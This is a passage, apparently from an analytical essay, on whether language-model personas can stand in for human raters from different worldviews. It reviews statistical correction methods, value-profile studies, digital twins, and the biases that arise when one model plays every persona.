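With a correlation of 0.28, the best λ is about a third. The estimate becomes 3.37 with a standard error of 0.115, only slightly below the 0.12 from human ratings alone. If the persona's ratings are uncorrelated with people's, the best λ is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

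### Why a weak correlation saves so little

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, express the benefit as an effective sample size. With a well-scaled prediction, n human answers are about as informative as n / (1 − R²) answers would be without it, where R² is the share of the variation in human answers that the prediction explains. For a single persona score, R² is the square of its correlation with the human answers, so a small correlation gives a much smaller R².

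| Correlation with human ratings | R² | 100 human ratings are worth | Human ratings needed to match 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.08 | 109 | 92 |
| 0.43 | 0.18 | 123 | 82 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 156 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 278 | 36 |

The correlation in the second row is close to the best measured for persona raters on a comparable task. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) had four models play raters with particular demographic characteristics and judge how harmful chatbot replies were. Their correlations with real people's ratings ran from 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, both now old models. Using these personas would save between 5 and 18 human ratings in every 100. The worldview personas may save fewer ratings than the table suggests, because willjgriff compared them with the averages of small groups, which are less noisy than single ratings.

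Researchers who have tried this on real data report gains of about the same size. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), who added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 14% when starting with only 100 human answers. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two large American surveys and found gains of 7 to 12% with statistical models trained on survey data, and smaller gains with language models.

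Personas are limited partly because people are inconsistent. Hullman and colleagues note that the same person often answers the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict this variation. They also ask whether the human answers needed to measure a model's bias reliably would have been enough without the model. For worldview personas, at the correlations reported so far, they usually would have been, and the correction makes such personas safe mainly by giving them very little weight.

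A researcher who will accept some bias can use even fewer human respondents. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. They then averaged a model's prediction with real answers, counting the prediction as a fixed number of extra respondents. On older surveys, the strongest model's prediction counted as 23 random respondents, so combining it with 20 real respondents is as accurate, on average, as using 43 real respondents. PPI with a correlation of 0.28 would make the same 20 respondents as accurate as 22.

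Bang and colleagues, by contrast, use the model's actual numbers and not just their correlation with people's, so the model's bias on each question stays in the result. The worst tenth of the questions caused half of the best model's squared error. The benefit is also fixed at the equivalent of 23 extra respondents, which helps a panel of 20 a great deal but adds almost nothing to a survey of 10,000.

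### Showing the model human data first

Human ratings can also go into the prompt before the model rates anything. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on pairs of messages written by AI agents. The annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something the task required, and explained why. Four judge models, none playing a persona, then assessed new messages for the same situations, with and without the original pair's annotations in the prompt. With the annotations, the judges' average agreement with one another rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

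Judges that read the same annotations will agree more with each other even if the annotations are wrong. A better test compares the judges with labels that Tamber and colleagues carefully assigned to 60 messages. Without annotations, the judges' average agreement with these labels was 0.45 on leaks and 0.29 on omissions. With annotations of the other message in the pair, it rose to 0.54 and 0.37. Adding annotations of the message being judged raised it to 0.59 and 0.47, but the middle condition is closer to real use, since nobody has yet annotated a new message. The annotators' own majority verdict scored 0.62 and 0.39, so on leaks the models still did worse than the human annotators.

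The equivalent for a worldview panel would be to show a libertarian persona how real libertarians had rated earlier answers to the same question. Tamber and colleagues did not try this, and they used their own judgment, not any group's, as the standard of correctness.

Bang and colleagues come closer with political subgroups, and report much larger gains. Without human data, the strongest model's estimate for a demographic or political subgroup was worth 27 members of that group. When the prompt included the whole population's answers to the question, the estimate was worth 163. Most of the gain arises because a model tends to make similar mistakes about a group and about the whole population, so those mistakes largely cancel out when it estimates only the difference between them.

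That suggests a worldview panel could cost less if it measured how the general public rates a chatbot's answer, then had the model estimate how much libertarians would differ. The evidence is narrow, though, because the subgroup results come mainly from one American pollster around an election, when the differences between parties were widely reported.

A researcher can include some human ratings in the model's prompt and use others to correct its scores afterward. The researcher can't also use the ratings in the prompt to measure the gap between the model's scores and human ratings, because the model was already given them.

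### Where survey histories helped

If personas are valid only under certain conditions, researchers need to know those conditions in advance. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a Dutch panel that surveys the same people every year. They built personas of panel members from 34 background facts and the members' answers before 2023. Three models then used these personas to predict the same people's later answers in two tasks, each covering 500 people.

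On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT 5.4 matched 48% of answers exactly with no information about the person, 51% with background facts, and 53% with a written profile and the most relevant earlier answers. Years of survey history therefore added very little to the prediction of individual answers. The simulated distribution of answers to each question improved much more. Its distance from the real distribution, measured on a scale where 0 means identical, fell from 0.53 to 0.31.

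The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and furthest for leisure, social integration and personality. Jia and colleagues suggest that values are stable and show up in a person's earlier answers, whereas leisure depends on the details of that person's life. The pattern is encouraging for worldview personas, which are mostly about politics and religion.

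The personas were most accurate on questions where people mostly agreed and for respondents with common patterns of answers. Guessing the majority answer would also do well on such questions, and they don't require a panel of opposed worldviews. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real respondents into clusters of people who answered alike across many questions, then did the same with the personas. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance, agreement between the two sets of clusters was 0.011 or less in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and persona type, and 0.133 in the other. A worldview is roughly a cluster of this kind, so personas that reproduce the answers to each question separately may still fail to reproduce the worldviews.

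### Carrying a correction to new items

A gap measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. Suppose the +0.9 gap arose mostly because the libertarian persona rated answers about redistribution too harshly, and next month's answers are all about technology, where the persona's ratings are only 0.1 too low. Adding 0.9 would make the new average 0.8 too high, a much larger error than the 0.1 that would remain without any correction.

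Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, work out when a researcher may apply a gap measured in earlier work to a new task. The new and old tasks must be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. The new gap is then no more likely than any of the old ones to be the largest or the smallest.

Suppose a researcher has measured the gap on 19 earlier batches of answers, and the gaps ranged from +0.2 to +1.5. The new batch brings the total to 20 gaps, so the chance that its gap is the largest or smallest is 2 in 20. If the persona's mean on the new batch is 2.4, the researcher can therefore say with 90% confidence that a human panel would have averaged between 2.6 and 3.9. The interval is this wide because no person has rated the new batch.

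Tan and Zrnic tested the approach on simulated answers about how warmly Americans feel toward various groups, using 33 tasks from an earlier survey as the historical data. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were too narrow and very inaccurate. The widened intervals contained the true averages at about the stated rate.

When the tasks are not exchangeable, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much they differ. A researcher can limit this weakening by giving more weight to similar past tasks, but measuring how much the new task differs from them would require the human ratings the method was meant to avoid. A new chatbot, a new topic or an update to the rater model is a reason to doubt that the old gaps still apply.

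The mix of raters can change, as well as the mix of items. Guerdan and colleagues point out that paid online raters tend to be younger and better educated than the public, and that some refuse to rate the most sensitive material. In a partly simulated test on chatbot safety ratings, they drew the human ratings from a different mix of people and conversations than the one they wanted to describe. Intervals from the later version of PPI should have contained the true average 95% of the time, but did so only about 1% of the time.

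Their own method gives extra weight to human ratings from the kinds of people and conversations that the sample has too few of, and predicts the human rating partly from the persona's rating. It works if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. On the same data, its intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, which is far better but still short of 95%.

The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same reply alike in both populations. For a libertarian panel, recording age and education would not be enough. The researcher would have to record how strongly each rater holds libertarian values, or the correction would reflect only the libertarians who happened to sign up.

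### Single ratings stay uncorrected

Suppose the persona rates two answers 2 each, while libertarians rate one of them 1 and the other 5. The libertarians' ratings differ from the persona's by −1 and +3, so the mean gap is +1. Adding that gap to the persona's average gives 3, which matches the libertarians' average, but adding it to each rating gives two 3s, both wrong by two points. The correction is valid only for the average over the full population of items the sample was drawn from, not for individual items or subsets of them.

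A developer seldom wants the average from a panel. To compare five chatbots, the researcher needs a separate gap for each, and 100 human ratings leave only 20 per chatbot. The human ratings alone then give each gap a standard error of about 0.27, which is too large to distinguish chatbots that differ by a few tenths of a point.

A bridging score needs its own correction, because correcting each persona's average rating doesn't correct the penalty for disagreement. The researcher would need all the groups to rate the same sampled answers, then calculate the human bridging scores and correct the average persona bridging score by the mean gap between the two. Each group would also need several raters per answer, because with only one, personal quirks look like disagreement between groups and lower the human scores.

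### Forecasting people and including them

Everything so far treats human ratings as a quantity to estimate. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) object to this in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*. They reviewed 13 papers and 3 commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with language models, and judged 10 of the 16 to be broadly in favor. The usual reasons for replacement were speed, lower cost, more diverse data and protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome many of the technical problems, but their main argument would hold even if the models were perfectly accurate.

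Agnew and colleagues hold that participation, in its original sense in public planning, gives people some power over the result. A human rater can decline to answer, withdraw their data, complain that the question is loaded, or go to a regulator or a newspaper. A persona does none of this, so the developer keeps all the power over the result. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have excluded or exploited before, because a simulation offered as a remedy for their exclusion still leaves them out.

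How far this counts against a persona panel depends on what its owner claims for it. A developer who uses personas to catch an answer that will infuriate religious users is making a prediction, which only has to be right. A company that announces that people from eight worldviews approve of its chatbot is claiming a kind of consent, and even an accurate prediction is no substitute for that. Many human panels would not establish consent either, since someone who scores nine answers on a website has no say over the questions or how the scores are used. Agnew and colleagues are equally critical of participation in name only.

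One reply is that a forecast can still help decide whom to ask and about what. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, study how to choose the number of people for each question before any of them have answered. Bang and colleagues found that asking 50 people every question, with a model's help, was equivalent to 81 respondents per question, while asking 100 people half the questions and leaving the rest to the model was equivalent to 72. They recommend postponing questions that have a recent human answer and using the interviews for new ones.

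Used this way, personas could pick the 50 answers out of 1,000 that are most likely to divide people, so that a panel spends its time on those. Hullman and colleagues consider this less risky than substitution, but they warn that the models' rankings will be coarser than they look. The selection could also be circular, because personas that can't predict what offends a small religious community won't pick the answers its members would want to see. Bang and colleagues therefore advise keeping full human samples for populations with little presence online, where the models did worst.

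Beyond a better choice of respondents, Agnew and colleagues want participants to help set the agenda and then monitor whether any simulated stand-ins represent their concerns. A forecast of ratings can't help set the agenda, because it covers only questions that somebody else has already chosen.

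## How far shared values determine a rating

Supporters and critics of persona raters disagree partly about how far people's values determine the ratings they give. Even a model that understood libertarian values perfectly could predict each libertarian's ratings only if those values settled nearly every rating. Otherwise, its libertarian persona would often be wrong about individuals and could at best give the group's average.

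### Measuring someone's values

To match people to a persona, a researcher has to measure their values. One standard tool is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers the 19 values in Schwartz's circle. It has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them from 1 to 6. One item, in paraphrase, describes someone who thinks it is important to follow rules even when nobody is watching.

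Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, gave the questionnaire to 959 Americans and scored it in the usual way:

value score = average rating on that value's items − average rating on all items

Suppose Ana's ratings average 5 on the rule-following items and 4 on the whole questionnaire, while Ben's average 4 and 3. Subtracting the second average from the first gives both a score of +1. This removes the effect of some people's habit of choosing high numbers for everything, but it also removes real differences in strength. If Ana cares more than Ben about almost everything, the scores won't show it. People with the same profile therefore share priorities but may not hold them equally strongly.

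A worldview also includes more than values. A libertarian and a socialist may both care most about independence and fairness but disagree about whether markets or governments protect those values better. They disagree largely about how the world works, and a values questionnaire doesn't cover such beliefs. willjgriff's survey came closer to measuring worldviews by asking about political positions, though it sorted people into groups only loosely.

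### Why the same values can lead to different ratings

The food-stall answer said that licences keep customers safe and that a small fee pays for the inspections. Two people with identical value profiles could rate it differently. One may know that a licence in their city takes four months to get, while the other has never thought about it. One may have run a stall. One may give a 2 to any answer they disagree with, while the other gives a 2 only to answers that make them angry.

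Raters who share values may also disagree about what the answer is about. A calculation that Poole and Jahanbakhsh designed for choosing which of a user's values should guide a chatbot's reply helps illustrate this. A language model rates each value's relevance to the user's question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and they multiply that rating by the user's score for the value. The two values with the highest products guide the reply.

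Suppose two people both score +1.0 on freedom of action and +0.8 on safety. One thinks the food-stall answer is mainly about safety (relevance 1) and partly about freedom (0.5). Her products are 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for freedom, so she will probably like the answer. The other reverses the two relevances. His products are 0.4 for safety and 1.0 for freedom, so he will probably dislike it.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations and found a conflict between a person's own values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. They want the chatbot's replies to reflect the user's priorities, but don't claim that a value profile predicts what someone will choose.

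There is good evidence that people see different values in the same text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. Each person annotated 30 posts, for a total of 32,370 annotations, and a typical post had six raters. Participants first had to complete a short training session and pass a test on what some of the values meant.

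The raters still agreed very little. For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared how two people ranked the 19 values by strength, and the average correlation was only 0.20. They note that this measure understates agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each see a single value in a post and choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The average distance between one person's rating and the other raters' average is easier to interpret. It was 1.1 points on the seven-point scale, and about 1.6 points for caring and humility.

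In one post, a professional football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One participant thought the post was about gratitude to the people who inspire us, and another thought it was about the player's success. Both readings are valid, but a persona's rating has to be based on one of them, even though the people it represents may be divided between the two.

Some of these differences are stable habits. Participants also answered 25 extra questions about the posts and values that people in an earlier trial had disagreed on most. Epstein and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on other annotations, and it agreed with individuals at 0.29. Adding each person's 25 answers raised that to 0.33. Without the training, GPT-4o reached 0.17, slightly below the agreement between two people.

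Epstein and colleagues didn't group the raters by their values, so the results don't show how much people with the same values disagree. They also asked raters which values a post expressed, not whether they approved of the post. Even so, for eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. People who share values may therefore read texts more alike than these raters did, but probably not on every value.

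### Values inferred from past ratings

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* estimates more directly how well a description of someone's values predicts their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro some of a person's ratings and asked it to list values or beliefs the person might have, telling it that it could speculate. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then used the list to predict the person's other ratings. They trained Gemma on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

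To measure how much the list helped, they looked at the probability the model had given to each rating the person actually chose:

loss = −log(probability of the actual rating)

usable information = average loss without the list − average loss with the list

If the list raises the probability a model assigns to someone's actual rating from 50% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the list provides 0.18 units of usable information. Confident wrong predictions raise the loss sharply, so a model can't do well on this measure by overstating its confidence.

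Value profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in past ratings, but they removed only a small share of the model's uncertainty about how a person would rate. On a set of hate-speech judgments, the average loss was 0.569 when the model had no information about the rater. Including past ratings in the prompt lowered the loss by 0.079, and including the value profile instead lowered it by 0.060. The profile therefore kept 76% of the usable information in the past ratings but removed only 11% of the model's original uncertainty. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two large sets of human ratings.

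| Share of the original loss removed | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American political opinions | 13% | 12% | 16% |
| Hate speech | under 1% | 11% | 14% |
| Toxicity in chatbot conversations | under 1% | 11% | 16% |

Even with a person's own past ratings, about 85% of the uncertainty remained. Values may determine more of a rating than the 11 or 12% in the table, because the predicting model was small and each profile came from a limited number of ratings. Still, the figures suggest that knowing someone's values is far from enough to predict their rating.

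In a fourth data set, ValuePrism, each "rater" is an abstract value, right or duty rather than a person, with judgments on whether various actions are moral by that standard. With the value specified, the model's loss fell by 42%, and it predicted 80% of the judgments correctly. The tasks differ from those in the other data sets, so the comparison with people is imperfect. But a libertarian persona is similar to these abstract raters, because its prompt contains only libertarian principles. It would be surprising if actual libertarians were equally predictable.

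### Whether this supports personas written from a label

The profiles came from people's own ratings, whereas a worldview persona starts from a label such as "libertarian". For the chatbot conversations, the profiles included entries such as "Narrow definition of toxicity" and "Inconsistency in application of criteria", and one listed a possible misunderstanding of the task instructions. These entries describe how people rate more than what they value. They help predict ratings, but nobody could infer them from the word "libertarian". So some of the 70% comes from information that a worldview description wouldn't include.

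In another, more encouraging experiment, Sorensen and colleagues replaced the individual profiles with eight shared ones and assigned each rater to the one that fitted best, which is much closer to a panel of eight worldviews. For political opinions, the shared profiles kept 77% of the information in past ratings, compared with 74% for individual profiles. For the chatbot conversations, they kept 93%, compared with 71%. On some subjects, a few well-chosen descriptions can evidently preserve as much information as a separate one for each rater. On hate speech, though, the shared profiles kept only 46%, compared with 76% for the individual ones.

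These eight descriptions also had an advantage, because the researchers chose them from 100 candidates for how well they predicted ratings, and assigned them to people based on those people's past ratings.

The quality of the description matters too. For the chatbot conversations, profiles that two smaller models wrote from the same ratings did not improve predictions over having no information about the rater, and may have made them slightly worse. Predictions also got worse when Sorensen and colleagues did not train the predicting model on human ratings, and most persona raters are not trained this way. Instruction-tuned models chose the right rating more often than base models on five of the six data sets, but their probabilities were less trustworthy.

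Value profiles are therefore good evidence that a short text can contain useful information about how someone rates things, but weak evidence that a text written from a worldview label will. Researchers could test this more directly by giving people a values questionnaire, writing descriptions from their answers alone, and using those descriptions to predict ratings the model has never seen.

### Adding more about the person

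A longer description might help if a few lines about values leave so much undetermined. In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn up to 232 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey into a life story. The model then predicted the person's answer to each new question three times, focusing once on their beliefs and reasoning, once on their emotions, and once on their habits and circumstances. A final step weighed the explanations for the three predictions and chose one answer.

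This raised accuracy by more than 10% compared with a standard method that looks up only the past answers most relevant to each question. Accuracy also rose as the story drew on more answers. Du and colleagues found the largest gains on questions about happiness and social values. Both the amount of information a prompt contains about a person and the way it presents that information evidently matter. But this system predicts survey answers from hundreds of other answers to the same survey, which is much more information than a worldview persona provides.

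*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of description of the same people. In the study, 1,052 American adults each wrote a short paragraph about themselves, talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, and completed surveys. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the answer to each target question and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the model's information.

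Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. No one else's values are closer to a person's than their own, so two people who share only their values should agree less often than that.

The last column of this table shows how far each prediction gets from guessing the most common answer toward matching the person's own consistency.

| What the prediction uses | Same answer as the person | Distance covered |
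|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The self-written paragraph is the entry most like a worldview persona, and predictions based on it were hardly better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Participants wrote about their background and personality, so a paragraph about their values might have worked better. The comparison also puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because finding the most common answer requires asking people the question first. Still, a short description of a person seems to be a poor basis for predicting their opinions, even with a recent model.

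Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, which makes the results look better. By that measure, the best simulation here scores 92%, but guessing the most common answer scores 75%. Peng and colleagues cite two earlier studies of digital twins with scores of 85% and 88%. Those scores are hard to judge without knowing what a simple guess would score.

In their own study, the twins' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.20, and the twins were not significantly more accurate than personas built only from demographics. This looks much worse than the results from Park and colleagues, whose best simulation got two-thirds of the way to matching people's consistency with their own answers.

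The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues mostly used people's attitudes to predict other attitudes. Peng and colleagues used personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices to predict responses to new material, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The newer model may have helped too, but Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money. Rating a chatbot's answer about taxes lies between these tasks, because it depends on both the rater's attitude to taxes and their reaction to a specific piece of text.

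Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in their twins. The twins differed too little from one another and followed demographic stereotypes too closely. They represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases, and made more rational choices than people do.

More information about each person reduces some of these faults. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions and found that combining interviews with surveys closed about half of the typical gap between demographic simulations and people. Simulated attitudes line up with political ideology more neatly than real ones do, and the extra information removed 60% of that excess. It also removed 57% of the shortfall in variety. However, it did not make the simulated people less rational in economic games, where they are more rational than real people. Much of what looks like a model's caricature of a group may therefore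 come from having too little information about its members, as is normal with a worldview persona.

### What one score per worldview leaves out

Suppose libertarians' ratings of an answer have a mean m and a standard deviation s, and a libertarian persona gives it a single score c. Compared with a randomly chosen libertarian,

expected squared error = (c − m)² + s²

The persona can reduce only the first term, and it does best by scoring the answer exactly m. If s is 1.2 points, a perfect persona will still typically be 1.2 points away from an individual libertarian. A single persona score is therefore at best an estimate of the group's mean judgment, and a low correlation with individuals doesn't prove that the persona has misunderstood the group. For example, the fair target for Suchecki and Florès's personas was the 0.44 correlation between real answers and the typical answer for each profile,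 rather than 1.

Models may not reproduce even the average human answer. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. They compare this to the error from asking about ten people, which is slightly generous because the average error from asking n random people is about 0.8/√n standard deviations, or 0.35 when n is about five.

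Using only group means can also change which answers look acceptable to everyone. In this invented example, four libertarians and four collectivists rate three answers. The last two columns give bridging scores with λ set to 0.5, the first calculated from the two group means and the second from all eight ratings.

| | Libertarians | Collectivists | From group means | From all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
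| Answer A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Answer C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A panel with one perfect persona per worldview would give A and B the same score, although half of each group gave B the lowest possible rating. It would also put B above C, which nobody rated below 2. The reason is that

variance of all ratings = variance of the group means + average variance within groups

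and a panel of single scores contains only the variance of the group means. An answer about abortion could easily divide both groups the way B does. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether libertarians and collectivists differ on average. It matters a lot to one who wants to avoid answers that many people find unreasonable.

A panel could represent this disagreement by using several personas for each worldview. Sorensen and colleagues tried something similar, using 100 value profiles per item, not grouped by worldview, to predict how often two raters would agree. Their predictions tended to be higher for items on which people agreed more, but they explained less than a fifth of the variation in agreement. Each item had only about five ratings, so some of that shortfall comes from noise in the measured human agreement.

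## What changes when one model plays every part

Adding a persona to a panel helps only if it contributes something the others don't. Six human raters have different histories, so they mostly make different mistakes. When one model plays six personas, any quirk in how it reads an answer can affect all six ratings. Supporters and critics of persona raters also disagree about whether the personas are separate viewpoints or variations on the model's own.

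### How a shared bias can look like consensus

A rater model might score polite, well-organized answers generously, whichever persona it is playing. Or its own opinion might affect every persona's rating. Suppose three groups of people disagree mildly about an answer that the model itself would give a 5. Each persona's rating might then be halfway between its group's real opinion and that 5 (λ = 0.5).

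| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | SD | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 2.59 |
| Personas, all one point too generous | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 3.59 |
| Personas, halfway to the model's own 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.41 | 3.80 |

A bridging score is meant to detect when opposed groups approve of an answer, and both biases make it look as if they do. The pull toward the model's own rating is worse because it also hides some of the disagreement.

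Averaging ratings does not remove an error that the raters share. More runs would therefore leave that error in place, and so would more worldviews if the same bias affected their ratings too.

A shared bias that varies from answer to answer also distorts the correlations between personas. Suppose two groups' ratings correlate at −0.6, and the model reproduces both sets of ratings exactly, except that it adds the same error to both, and this error varies as much as the ratings do. The personas' ratings would then correlate at +0.2, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the two groups mildly agree.

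Personas played by one model can share a bias even when they disagree more than the people they represent. The worldview panel exaggerated the gap between libertarians and globalists, but all of its personas could still have overrated smooth prose.

### Replacing the rater model

Mistral's model played every persona in the main runs of willjgriff's project. When Llama 3.3 70B played them instead, most became approving, and the correlations between them changed. The correlation between the Collectivist and the Globalist fell from 0.72 to 0.41, and the weak opposition between the two technology personas nearly disappeared. Only the opposition between the Libertarian and the Collectivist stayed about the same, at −0.65 compared with −0.66 under Mistral.

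The lower Collectivist–Globalist figure is more likely to come from crowded scores than from a simple shared bias. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, the personas have little room to show what they agree about, and random differences matter more. A simple shared bias doesn't explain the pattern, because raising every score equally would leave the correlations unchanged, and a shared error that varied by answer would tend to raise them.

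The economic result is the most trustworthy of these, partly because human Libertarians' ratings also correlated negatively with the Collectivist persona's. But the near-identical figures are partly luck. With 54 answers, a correlation of −0.66 has a margin of error from about −0.5 to −0.8, and in the later, larger run the same pair's correlation was only −0.48. Both models could also show this opposition because they learned it from the same decades of argument about taxes.

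According to willjgriff, the economic opposition and Grok's place as the most polarizing of the three models both held when the rater model changed, but everything else should be treated as specific to Mistral until human ratings confirm it. That is the right conclusion, and it applies to the project's main finding too. The size of the progressive lean depends on how harshly the Libertarian rates and how generously the Globalist does, and both changed with the rater model. The error bars on the bridging scores don't cover this, because they show how much scores vary between answers, not between rater models.

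The same caution applies to any finding from a single rater model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one persona attribute at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how much the answer moved. They tested 57 attributes in seven small open models, before and after each model's further training. The further training strengthened some attributes' effects much more than others, and in OLMo-3 it strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. When the researchers used the pattern of changes in one model to predict the changes in another, the predictions were worse in 40 of 42 tests than multiplying every effect by the same number. So finding that Mistral exaggerates libertarians more than nationalists is poor evidence that Llama does too.

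The model whose personas differ most may not match people best. willjgriff considers Mistral more "steerable", and its personas did distinguish better between answers. In a separate comparison with human surveys, though, Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the match with people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a test of eight models, similarly found that the models most faithful to their personas exaggerated differences in traits far beyond what people show, a pattern that Mistral's exaggerated personas fit.

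### How much the persona contributes

Researchers have tried to measure how much of a model's output comes from the persona and how much from the model playing it. *Stable Personas* (2026) had several models answer an ADHD questionnaire as people with symptoms of different intensity. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) simulated a social network in which different models controlled the accounts, and counted the comments each account's posts attracted. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two models rewrite complaints in the voices of different personas, and measured how the rewriting changed the estimated probability of a monetary remedy.

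| Outcome | Variation explained by persona | Variation explained by model |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD questionnaire score | 92.3% | 0.3% |
| Comments per post, four models | 5.6% | 31.7% |
| Probability of a monetary remedy for the same complaint | 1.6% | 47% |

The results differ so much mainly because the tasks do. The ADHD personas' descriptions nearly determined their answers. A social media persona's short biography doesn't determine how many replies its posts will attract, so the model's writing style had more influence. Shared bias is particularly clear in the complaints study, where the choice of rewriting model shifted all the versions of a complaint together.

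A worldview persona probably falls between these extremes. The Libertarian prompt nearly determines the rating of an answer that recommends higher taxes, but not the rating of a cautious answer about gene editing. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Giving a model an ideological persona explained about 11% to 25% of the variation in its political stance, depending on the model, and differences between items explained most of the rest.

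The choice of model can also change scores substantially when the model isn't representing a group. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in depression scores, while differences between the people being scored accounted for about 10%. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), only 34.4% of the variation in scores across seven models reflected differences between the texts.

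### Many personas, similar answers

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) ran an early test of how much models' answers vary across personas, using a method they called role-play at scale. In *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, they generated random demographic profiles and had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer two questionnaires about morals and values as 200 of these personas. On average, about 60% of the personas chose the same answer from six options, and on some questions more than 95% did. The models leaned most consistently toward avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Lee and colleagues call this inertia, a default outlook that persists whatever the persona.

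Lee and colleagues then repeated the test with two more sets of 200 personas, and the average answers from the three sets correlated at about 0.99. This is weak evidence of inertia, because average answers from two random samples of 200 real people would also correlate at about 0.99 if individual answers to each question had a standard deviation of 1.2 and the questions' averages had one of 0.8. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individuals. The concentration on one option is better evidence, but they don't compare it with human answers, and most people also agree that hurting a defenseless animal is wrong.

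In later work, Rozen and colleagues found with Schwartz's questionnaire that prompts naming a value change models' answers much more than random demographic facts do. But *The Chameleon's Limit* found that sampling more personas from one model did not produce a population as varied as people, and that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family polarized traits more than smaller ones. Personas from newer models can differ a great deal and still cover the wrong range of opinion, whereas the earlier concern was that they barely differed.

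Personas made little difference to how a model rated street photographs in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, April 2026). The study combined gender, income, politics and personality into 24 personas and ran 50 copies of each on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each copy rated 50 photographs on a five-point scale from negative to positive, giving nearly 60,000 ratings. In half of the persona-photograph pairs, at least 98% of that persona's copies gave the same rating. This agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers had set the model to choose its most likely answer almost every time, but it means the study's 1,200 "agents" amount to at most 24 raters.

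Those 24 hardly differed from one another. On a scale from −2 to +2, low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income ones −0.04. Conservatives and progressives differed by only 0.10, and men and women not at all. The personas also gave more extreme ratings than people did, with 78% of their ratings at either end of the scale, compared with 35% of human ratings. Without a persona, the same model gave 65 to 66% extreme ratings, and its ratings matched the human majority as well as or better than those of all 1,200 agents combined.

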